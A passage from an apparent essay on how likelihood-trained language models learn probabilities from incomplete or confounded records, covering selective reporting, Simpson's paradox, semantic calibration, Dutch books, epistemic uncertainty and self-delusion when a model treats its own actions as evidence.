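The model also learned how the database was compiled. UK Biobank draws on hospitals, family doctors, registries and participants' own reports, but it doesn't have every source for every person. When someone's hospital records are missing, the diseases that only hospitals diagnose are missing too. Delphi-2M predicts these diseases at ten times the rate, on average, for people who already have some other hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the factor is eight. Some of this difference is probably real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues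 conclude that some of it is an artefact of missing data. The artefact lowers the model's loss by helping it predict the next entry in the database, but it doesn't help predict who will fall ill.

### Selective reporting and hindsight

Human text is an incomplete record of outcomes because people choose which results to write up. Suppose 100 people try a repair that works half the time. Of the 50 who succeed, 40% post about it on a forum, and of the 50 who fail, 10% do. The forum then has 20 successes and 5 failures. A model that learns perfectly from these posts will estimate that the repair has an 80% chance of working, which matches the share of posts that report success but not the repair's actual success rate of 50%. More posts won't correct this estimate unless some come from people who counted every attempt. Selective reporting can also make failure look more common than it is, as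 when newspapers cover plane crashes but not safe flights.

Selective reporting might be one reason why GPT-4 predicted effects twice as large as those measured in the survey experiments. Those experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans beforehand, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide. Many of the studies in a model's training data were not preregistered, and journals have long preferred striking findings. This explanation is a guess, though, and the models may simply overestimate how much people respond to whatever differs between two prompts.

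Hindsight can distort a record even when people report every result. In a hypothetical example, a software team writes a log entry for each of 1,000 deployments after learning whether it succeeded. A warning that has nothing to do with failure appears before 100 of them. Fifty deployments fail, including five that had the warning, and the engineers mention it in all five entries because they are looking for a cause. The warning also appeared before 95 successful deployments, but the engineers mention it in only five of those entries because it seems unimportant. Half of the ten entries that mention the warning therefore report a failure, although only 5% of the deployments with the warning failed.

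A model trained on this log will learn that the warning means a 50% chance of failure. On a live system, the chance is 5% with or without the warning. The entries are accurate and none is missing, but the writers chose what to mention after they knew the result, so the mention is evidence of the result. Single words can have a milder form of the same problem. A history that calls a decision "fateful" tells the reader roughly how it turned out, but nobody could have known to call it that when it was made.

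Records that a machine prints in order, such as test logs or the moves of a chess game, don't have this problem. Dated records can still have it if later events determined whose records exist. Most participants joined UK Biobank between the ages of 40 and 70, so the database covers someone's thirties only if that person lived long enough to join, and it contains no deaths before recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues found that this distorts Delphi-2M's estimates of mortality and, indirectly, its estimates for diseases that often kill, such as cancer.

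### When the sickest patients get the better drug

Suppose a clinic records every patient and result without hindsight, and the only problem is how the clinicians chose the treatment. They treat 1,000 patients, 810 with a mild form of a disease and 190 with a severe form. Drug B is better for both groups, but it is expensive, so the clinicians mostly keep it for the severe cases.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
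|---|---|---|
| Mild cases cured | 640 of 800 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Severe cases cured | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All recorded cases cured | 670 of 900 (74%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Cured if all 1,000 patients got the drug | 705 (70.5%) | 805 (80.5%) |

If the notes give only the drug and the result, a model trained on them will learn that A cures 74% of patients and B cures 45%. Both figures match the notes, but giving everyone B would cure 80.5%, while giving everyone A would cure 70.5%, slightly below the clinic's current 71.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

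The two sets of figures weight the same cure rates differently. Writing s for severity:

P(cured | A) = Σₛ P(cured | A, s) P(s | A)

P(cured | do(A)) = Σₛ P(cured | A, s) P(s)

The first line uses the mix of patients who were given A, 89% of whom were mild cases, while the second uses the mix who walk into the clinic, 81% of whom are mild. The gap is far wider for B, because only 10% of the patients who got it were mild cases. In these notes, "B" is a sign that the clinician thought the patient was seriously ill, and predicting the notes well requires using that information.

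If the clinicians had recorded severity, a model could learn all four cure rates separately, and the rates would show that B does better in each group. Real text often includes such details, and a capable model can use them. But this depends on writers mentioning whatever influenced their choice, and clinicians respond to many things they never write down, such as how a patient looks on arrival. Even with severity recorded, the 90% cure rate for mild cases on B would be based on ten patients. The best remedy would be to run a randomised trial and publish it, since the report would contain figures close to the 70.5% and 80.5%. A model trained on both the notes and the report would then have two conflicting sets of figures, and which set it used might depend on whether the question looked more like a clinic note or a journal article.

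### Learning how to experiment from other people's experiments

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn only associations, like the 74% and the 45%. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found a partial way around this limit. A model that can't learn causal relationships from its data might still learn from that data how to discover them.

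Lampinen and colleagues built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others, and changed these connections for every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others. It then used the results to make one target variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions in records of these episodes, using only a likelihood objective. D had no effect on E in any of the training episodes.

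In the test, the network chose its own actions in systems where E depended most strongly on D. It ran the experiments, found the connection and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the network also learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

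The network learned about D and E from its own experiments during the test, and Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that watching without intervening was not enough. It had learned only the procedure from the training records. Those records also avoided the clinic's problem, because the expert started from a random variable and then went through the others in order. Its choices didn't depend on the state of the system, so its experiments were true interventions. Much human text also records interventions, including reports of trials and accounts of someone debugging a program by changing one thing at a time. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone else reads the paper.

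Explanations can help where records are confounded. In another experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in all of colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. The researchers also trained some networks to predict short explanations that mentioned only shape, and others to predict explanations about texture. When they later separated the three features, each group chose objects by the feature in its explanations. A clinic note that reads "gave B because the case was severe" could similarly identify severity as the reason for the treatment. But the networks followed whichever feature the explanation mentioned, so a clinician's mistaken explanation would presumably influence a model just as much.

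Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base language model with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experiments to find which of three features mattered, and the answer was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then carry out the procedure when the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The test used one model and a handful of carefully selected prompts. All the systems in the paper were small and allowed few actions. The researchers expect models that also train by acting to learn more robust strategies.

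For the two drugs, the procedure is to give each one to comparable patients and count the cures. A model could learn this procedure from medical journals. It would also need someone to let it choose the treatments and then tell it who recovered to get the 80.5%.

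## Probabilities for outcomes that were never observed

If you ask a language model for the chance that a drug will cure a patient, it will give you a number whether or not anyone ever recorded a cure. Likelihood training can still produce good probabilities. For example, a base model's probabilities tend to match how often its answers to factual questions are right, although nobody trained it for that.

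A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates the total probability the model gives to Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore group answers by meaning. They sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and treat the largest group as the model's answer. That group's share of the samples is the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence roughly matches how often it is correct, so that about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are correct.

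### Why base models end up calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answers to some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every sentence that gives its favoured answer by 6/7 and that of every other sentence by 4/3. The favoured answer would then have 60% of the probability. In the 60% of cases where that answer is correct, the loss rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154 nats. In the other 40%, it falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288 nats. On average the loss falls by 0.023 nats per question, and such an easy reduction shouldn't still be available after long pretraining.

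This is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which requires some internal estimate of which answer it is likely to give. That estimate doesn't depend on having the right answer. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can forecast its own answers from the question alone.

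Only part of this argument has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no change of the kind described above would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such changes when the changes are easy to learn, but existing proofs support only a weaker version of that assumption. They also prove that if a network can forecast its own answers, a small addition to the network could make the change, but they do not prove that training would find the addition.

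The experiments are more convincing. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 of them on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the question sets covered general knowledge and two covered mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error showed no relation to their accuracy. A weaker model gets more questions wrong, but its sampled answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower.

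Instruction tuning often broke this calibration, usually by making the models overconfident. The theory applies to training with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on human preferences. Three versions of one Mistral model fit this account. The base model and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, further trained to favour the preferred answer in pairs of answers, was much worse.

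Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, broke calibration on mathematics. A model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem, so it can't adjust its first token accordingly. Base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but became underconfident when they reasoned this way. On school problems, the most common answer they reached by reasoning was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

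Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict which answers the model would give to a school mathematics problem, using only the problem itself. Where the add-on predicted these answers well, the model was well calibrated. The add-on's predictions were worst mainly where the model used chain-of-thought reasoning.

Most models in use in 2026 were trained with reinforcement learning, and many reason before they answer, so the good calibration applies more to the base model than to the product built from it.

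### When the text leaves out the result

The 0.023-nat reduction in loss depends on the true answer appearing in the training text. A model trained on the clinic notes that ended at the prescription can be perfectly calibrated about what clinicians prescribe, but its estimate of drug A's cure rate doesn't affect the loss. The model would give the same estimate whether the true rate was 40% or 70%, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of those cases.

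Real models are also trained on text about other drugs and other patients. GPT-4's forecasts of unpublished survey experiments suggest that what a model learns from such text can carry over to results that were not in it. But the calibration theory doesn't guarantee this. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, the theory strictly applies only to questions from the same distribution as the training text. They extend it to trivia and mathematics because pretraining covers so much similar material. They would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where what people write is often false.

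If nobody writes down the results of a decision, the training text can't correct even a large error in the model's probabilities for those results. When people report results selectively, likelihood training calibrates the model to what they report, not to everything that happened.

### The likeliest sentence and the likeliest event

When a model writes "the chance is 30%", the 30% is separate from the model's probability of writing that sentence. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system that chooses words by how likely they are to come next can't give coherent probabilities for events.

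His example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model's uncertainty is spread over three opinions about their chances:

| Weight the model gives the opinion | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If this model is asked about each outcome in a separate session and always outputs its most likely answer, it gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The last figure is 30% because the second and third opinions agree on it and together have 60% of the weight. These probabilities are inconsistent, because "A or B" cannot be less likely than B. If the model sampled its answers instead, it could also give different probabilities for A in different sessions.

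Someone could make money from these answers by selling the model a bet that pays $100 if A happens for $30 and a similar bet on B for $40, then buying from it a bet on "A or B" for $30. The model would pay $70 and receive $30. If either event happened, it would win $100 on one bet and owe $100 on another, and if neither happened, no bet would pay, so it would lose $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

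A person with the same uncertainty could take the weighted average, which is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21% for A. The average is 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which equals 21% + 25%. But nobody who holds one of the three opinions puts A at 21%, so a model that imitates these people would hardly ever write that number.

Goldstein finds the same problem in choices between actions. A model that is uncertain how to rank three actions may choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with 60% probability.

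The argument assumes that each question comes in a separate session. Goldstein accepts that a model able to see its earlier answers could make the next one consistent with them. The argument also assumes that the model spreads its probability over several numbers. If nearly all the probability were on "21%", the most likely sentence would report the average and the problem would disappear. Goldstein doubts that next-word training will produce such a model, because people write about chances in as many different ways as about anything else. He considers fine-tuning irrelevant because a fine-tuned model still outputs words according to their probabilities.

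Fine-tuning may matter more than that, because it can change which number the model is most likely to write. Suppose developers ask the model for the chance of A, wait to see whether A happens, and penalise the model by the Brier score. If the averages are right, A has a 21% chance, so writing "30%" has an expected penalty of 0.21 × 0.49 + 0.79 × 0.09 = 0.174, compared with 0.166 for writing "21%". Once the model has tried "21%", reinforcement learning would shift probability towards it, and likewise towards 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The model would still output likely sentences, but because of the training, they would be the ones whose numbers had scored well.

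Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a post-trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in a similar way. The model answered a question, then reasoned about its uncertainty and wrote the probability that the answer was wrong. To set a target for this probability, the researchers sampled several answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. They then used questions with known answers to convert this spread into a chance of error. The model received more reward the closer its stated probability was to the target.

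On held-out general-knowledge questions, the average gap between the stated chances and the actual error rates fell from 42 percentage points to 7. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.82. The gap also fell on school mathematics, which the training had not included, from 32 points to 3, although AUROC reached only 0.67.

Jenane and colleagues also trained a version with the Brier score as the reward. It ranked answers about equally well on both sets of questions, but its gap was 16 points on general knowledge and 33 on mathematics, no better than before training. These results come from one fairly small model. They show that post-training can make a stated probability track something other than the likelihood of the sentence, but both methods needed questions with known answers.

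A model's stated probability may also differ from whatever drives its choices. To check this, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, propose asking a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate session, asking it to choose a diagnosis. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% probability. If that number reflects all the information the model used about the disease, the model should diagnose the disease no more often in patients who have it than in those who don't. If it diagnoses the disease more often in patients who have it, its choices reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. Passing this test proves little, because a model that picked its probabilities and diagnoses at random would also pass.

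### Telling ignorance from chance

Even if a model's 50% prediction is calibrated, more information might still improve it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) illustrates this with coins. A model might give heads 50% because a coin is fair, or because some coins favour heads, others favour tails, and the model can't tell which kind it is predicting.

In one hypothetical town, every coin is fair. In another, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, though they all look alike. If the training data contain one toss of each coin, about half the tosses are heads in both towns. The model learns to give heads a 50% probability in either town, and its lowest possible average loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats per toss. Its output therefore can't show that each coin in the second town has a bias that more tosses would reveal.

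Tossing each coin twice would reveal the difference, because the two tosses match 50% of the time in the first town and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time in the second. After one head, a well-trained model should therefore give the same coin a 50% chance of another head in the first town and 82% in the second.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first when it predicts the second. They call this cheating, like peeking at another student's answer. An expert who already knows the true probabilities gains nothing by peeking, so if the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model was missing something. For any answer y, they calculate

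V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

where p(y) is the model's usual probability for y, and p(y | y) is its probability for y after seeing y as the first answer. For heads in the second town, V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The square root is 0.4, which is how far the model's 50% is from each coin's true 90% or 10%. In the first town, V is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared error in the model's probability, provided its predictions of pairs are calibrated.

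One test of the method used images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the model had to distinguish images that people find ambiguous from images it had not learned to recognise. The best model estimated its own squared error, summed over the labels, at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. A harder version of the task added labels and scrambled the middle of each image. The estimate rose to 0.153 and the actual error to 0.150.

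A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues tried this with eight networks, whose disagreement gave an error estimate of 0.014 on both tasks. The actual error was 0.053 on the easier task and 0.148 on the harder one.

The researchers also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". A low probability for one of these statements could mean that the model hasn't learned the digit, or that there are many true things to say about it. Dividing p(y) by p(y | y) corrects for the variety of true statements. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of false statements can't exceed 1 minus this ratio. The measured share was usually slightly below that limit, but a few ratios were above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model.

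In another test, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake in a simple grid game. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the ratio was low for routes that might cross it, so the model took safe routes when a rule rejected those with low ratios.

The method worked on the lake because the experts' choices depended on the danger. In the clinic, two independent prescriptions for each patient would show whether clinicians had noticed something missing from the model's data. They wouldn't show which drug works, since neither prescription records whether the patient recovered. To learn that, the model would need two independent results of the same treatment in the same circumstances. A doctor can't get the second result the way an engineer can by rerunning an unreliable program, because the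 patient can't be returned to the start of the illness.

Other researchers have looked for ways to measure a model's ignorance without collecting pairs. Papamarkou and colleagues describe one method that prompts the same model repeatedly and another that compares its internal representations with those of a reference model. They consider the question still partly unsettled. They also cite evidence that disagreement between networks becomes a less useful measure as models grow, because very large networks tend to agree and so appear to have little left to learn.

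### How results change a belief

A simple agent that tracks its own success rate illustrates how results change a belief. Let its belief be a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with density proportional to p⁷(1 − p) at success rate p and mean 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. An agent that started with all success rates equally likely would reach this belief after seven successes and one failure. By Bayes' rule, each further success observed adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second.

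| What reaches the agent | Updated belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No results from 1,000 actions | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
| 6 successes and 14 failures | Beta(14, 16) | 0.47 |
| Only the 6 successes, which it takes for the full record | Beta(14, 2) | 0.875 |

After 1,000 actions without observing a result, the agent has no more evidence about its success rate than when it started. It can't make up for this by predicting the results itself. It assigns probability 0.8 to the next action succeeding, which would raise its mean estimate to 9/11, and 0.2 to the action failing, which would lower it to 8/11. The weighted average, 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11, is still 0.8.

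An agent that sees all 20 results lowers its mean estimate to 0.47. But if satisfied customers write back and the others leave, only the six successes reach the agent. If it ignores this selection, its estimate rises to 0.875, although it succeeded in only 30% of the 20 attempts. It also becomes more certain, as the standard deviation of its belief falls from 0.12 to 0.08, compared with 0.09 for an agent that saw every result. If the true success rate is 30% and the agent still sees only successes, 1,000 actions from the original starting point would produce about 300 reports of success and a mean of 0.99.

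The agent can correct for the selection if it knows how the reports reach it. If it knows that it acted 20 times and that customers report every success, it can count the 14 unreported attempts as failures, which gives a mean of 0.47. If it knows that they report half the successes and none of the failures, six reports from 20 attempts suggest a success rate of about 60%, and its mean falls only to 0.76. If results go missing regardless of how they turned out, it can safely ignore the missing ones. The agent can't tell from the reports alone which of these is true. To find out, someone has to follow up all the cases, or a random sample of them, as the researchers in Kenya did when they phoned patients whether or not they had returned to the clinic.

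A language model doesn't necessarily update in this way when results appear in its context. Papamarkou and colleagues cite tests in which models' predictions violated the averaging rule that kept the agent's expected belief at 0.80. They suggest leaving the language model as it is and keeping the belief in the software that coordinates the model with other tools. In a coding system, this software would store a probability that the current program passes its tests. It would revise the probability after each message from a model or tool, giving more weight to sources whose earlier messages predicted the results well.

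Those weights have to come from past tasks with known results. The software must also allow for shared errors, since ten messages from one model are weaker evidence than ten from independent sources. It could count a model's statement that the program works as evidence, but weighting that statement requires comparing similar past statements with what happened when the programs ran.

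## How a model interprets its own actions

When doctors reserve a drug mostly for severe cases, a prescription for it is evidence that the patient's case is severe. If a model writes the same prescription from the notes alone, it adds no information about the patient, but it stays in the context and affects the model's later predictions. Training on doctors' records doesn't teach the model to distinguish its own prescriptions from a doctor's, because every prescription in those records came from a doctor.

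Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake self-delusion, and they explain it with a game small enough to work through in full.

### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened, a, and what was inside, o. The records do not include θ.

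As long as the model only watches, its predictions are correct. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert then opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

so the model predicts a prize with certainty, and the expert always finds one.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself, without knowing θ. It chooses by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its context contains the same text as before, and the same calculation makes it certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2, even though it will find the frog half the time.

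The expert's choice depended on θ, but the model's choice didn't. If we treat the model's choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, and so does the chance of finding it there:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The general formulas show where the two calculations differ. After the agent has seen the result o, they are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

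P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that we rescale the values so that they add up to 1 over all values of θ. The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would take action a. An agent can therefore learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that an intervention deletes the factor linking the action to its usual causes and keeps all the others. Applying this rule requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that ordinary conditioning would be correct if the choice of box determined where the prize went. The records of that game could look exactly like those of the original.

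### Repeated choices

In the two-box game, opening the box exposes the mistake quickly, but a mistake can last much longer when results are partly random. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model imitating this expert starts with no idea which arm is best and pulls arm 3. The formulas give these probabilities that arm 3 is the best one:

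| | Before the pull | After no payout | After a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice counted as evidence | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| Own choice treated as an intervention | 20% | 8% | 43% |

In the top row, the model's probability for arm 3 rises even when the arm gives no reward. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is a bad arm, but the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best one. Together, these factors double the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, every time the model pulls it and gets no reward.

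Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a bad arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same arm nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it pulled the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the model gets stuck, but the doubling of the odds explains why it gets stuck.

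### When the context reveals what the expert knew

The error disappears if the context contains all the information the expert used to decide. Once θ is in the context, the model's own choice provides no further evidence about it, so conditioning on that choice gives the same prediction as intervening. Recording the severity of each patient's illness removed the confounding in the clinic's records for the same reason.

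A partial clue makes the error smaller. If a note on the table names the right box 90% of the time, a model that opens the named box should expect a prize with 90% probability. If it counts its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, it expects a prize with certainty, so it is wrong by 10 percentage points instead of the 50 it would be wrong by without the note.

Language models often lack information that the writers of their training text had. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model may then predict later text as if its guess were correct. A coding agent could make a similar mistake when it edits a parser. Programmers tend to edit the parser after tracing a bug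 to it, so the agent could take its own edit as evidence that the bug was there, even if it made the edit on a hunch.

### Asking for success

Some developers train a model on records that begin with the result, then try to get good decisions by prompting it with "success". This can produce the same error, even if the training data contain no experts. Suppose everyone in the two-box game guesses. Half find the prize, and in every record marked "success" the player opened the right box. A model prompted with "success" will pick a box at random and then predict with certainty that the prize is inside.

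In the training records, the word "success" carried information about θ because someone added it after the game. In the prompt, it carries no such information, because someone typed it before the game without knowing θ. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is an action, so conditioning on the goal gives the model false information about hidden variables.

Prompting a model with a successful outcome can also lead to bad decisions. For example, a bond might reliably pay 5%, while a gamble doubles an investor's money one time in ten and otherwise loses all of it. Every training record marked "doubled" contains the gamble, so a model prompted with "doubled" will choose it.

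Douglas and colleagues describe a different error that conditioning on success can cause even when nothing is hidden. In their game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with hearts. A model trained on these players and prompted to win will therefore start with hearts two thirds of the time.

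If the model started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win, because every winner who started that way did so. It avoids this opening, which is the best one, because the random players usually made mistakes after it, even though the model would not.

### Learning from corrections and from one's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose preventing self-delusion by letting the model act during training while an expert who knows θ watches. The model opens a box, and the expert then names the box they would have opened. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, while the model's own choice stays in the history. The model also learns to predict the results as usual. It learns what an expert would do after actions taken without knowing θ.

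Recorded games can't replace the live expert, however many there are. If the expert in a record opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. Records in which an expert opened box 2 don't help, because the prize was in box 2 in those games. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from such records alone as an open problem.

A model does not need the expert if it can act and observe the results. In the two-box game, half of its own attempts end with the frog. Because it chose without knowing θ, P(a | θ) is the same for both values of θ and cancels from the formula. Conditioning and intervening therefore give the same answer for records of its own attempts, and ordinary next-token training on those records teaches it to expect a prize half the time.

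Douglas and colleagues used a simulated padlock with 15 switches to test how a model interprets its own actions. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The experts in the training records knew the whole code. From these records, the model could learn only the ten fixed positions, but after training it still tended to predict that the lock would open. The divergence between its predictions and the true chances was 1.39 nats. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own attempts, labelling the unsuccessful ones as failures, and the divergence fell to 0.18 nats.

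The model opened the lock 16.3% of the time before this fine-tuning and 17.1% afterwards. It got much better at predicting whether it had succeeded, but it did not succeed much more often, presumably because it could not learn from its own attempts five positions that changed every game.

For the card game, Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on its own successful games leads to optimal play. The chance of starting with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Both results come from small models and games with clear outcomes, so they show that the method can work, but not how well it works for language models.

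The input to a language model includes people's actions and the model's own, and the same words can appear in both. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating an observed word and the same word written by the model as different symbols, because they support different conclusions. This is only possible if the model can distinguish the words it wrote from the words it observed.

### Recognising one's own text

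Asvin G. and Lindsey measured output entropy to look for signs that models recognise their own text. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. Part of that gap arises because chat replies and web pages are different kinds of writing.

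For a fairer comparison, the researchers had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters, but close to zero for those with around 2 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap on the same answers.

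OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has published checkpoints from several stages of training, so Asvin G. and Lindsey could see when the effect appeared. The base model didn't show it. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' text, but only in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Elsewhere, it was higher. Training the model to prefer the better of two answers then made entropy lower on its own text wherever that text appeared. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers widened the gap further, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

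Part of the effect seems to come from an internal signal in these models for how unlikely the latest token was under their previous prediction. Artificially increasing this signal raised output entropy. A model's own text usually contains few tokens that it predicted to be unlikely.

Llama could also report when someone else had written the start of its reply. In one test, the researchers told it to think of a food, finish its answer, and then report whether anyone had supplied the opening. They began the answer for it with "Haggis is". Across five topics where detection worked reliably, the probability of Llama reporting that someone had supplied the opening was 56% to 99%. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that asked about haggis, or about its equivalent in the other topics. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to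 16% on the fifth. This suggests that Llama compares its reply with what it had intended to write.

But a model could recognise its own text and still treat it as evidence. For example, it could know that it chose box 1 and still be certain of finding the prize there. Low entropy doesn't show that a model has avoided this mistake, because a model that took "Maxwell" for a fact would also become more certain about what to write next. Asvin G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and didn't test agents whose context mixes their own writing with files and tool outputs.

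### Do models discount their own answers?

A test of discounting should compare how much a model's estimate changes after its own choice and after someone else makes the same choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it reconsider, sometimes with its first answer hidden. They also varied whether it received advice, which they said came from another model.

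Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown. The shown answer added no new information, because Gemma had produced it from the same question. Yet when Gemma received no advice, showing the answer made it overconfident by 21 percentage points, while its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. Gemma didn't blindly copy the answer it was shown, since it changed the answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers inserted wrong answers to a very easy question.

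The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that another model had given the first answer. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is nearly the reverse of what Gemma should do, since another model's answer might contain information that Gemma lacks. It also doesn't quite match self-delusion. If Gemma had treated its own answer as an expert's, we would expect it to give another model's answer some weight too. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the effect came from a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers.

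*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The 14 models tested, none of them reasoning models, corrected mistakes much less often in their own turn. Tsui calls the relative drop in correction rate the "blind spot", and it averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in the user's message would correct about 28% in its own turn.

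Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data, in which assistants almost never correct themselves. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% on average. So the models could often find the mistake but didn't check their own turn for it. The fine-tuning data could have taught them to treat the assistant's turn as a sign that the text is correct, much as the padlock model learned to treat an expert's moves as a sign that the lock would open.

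These experiments varied whose turn the mistake was in, but not who had written it. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The effect may therefore be much smaller for a model's own errors, though the models probably didn't know how to correct some of them.

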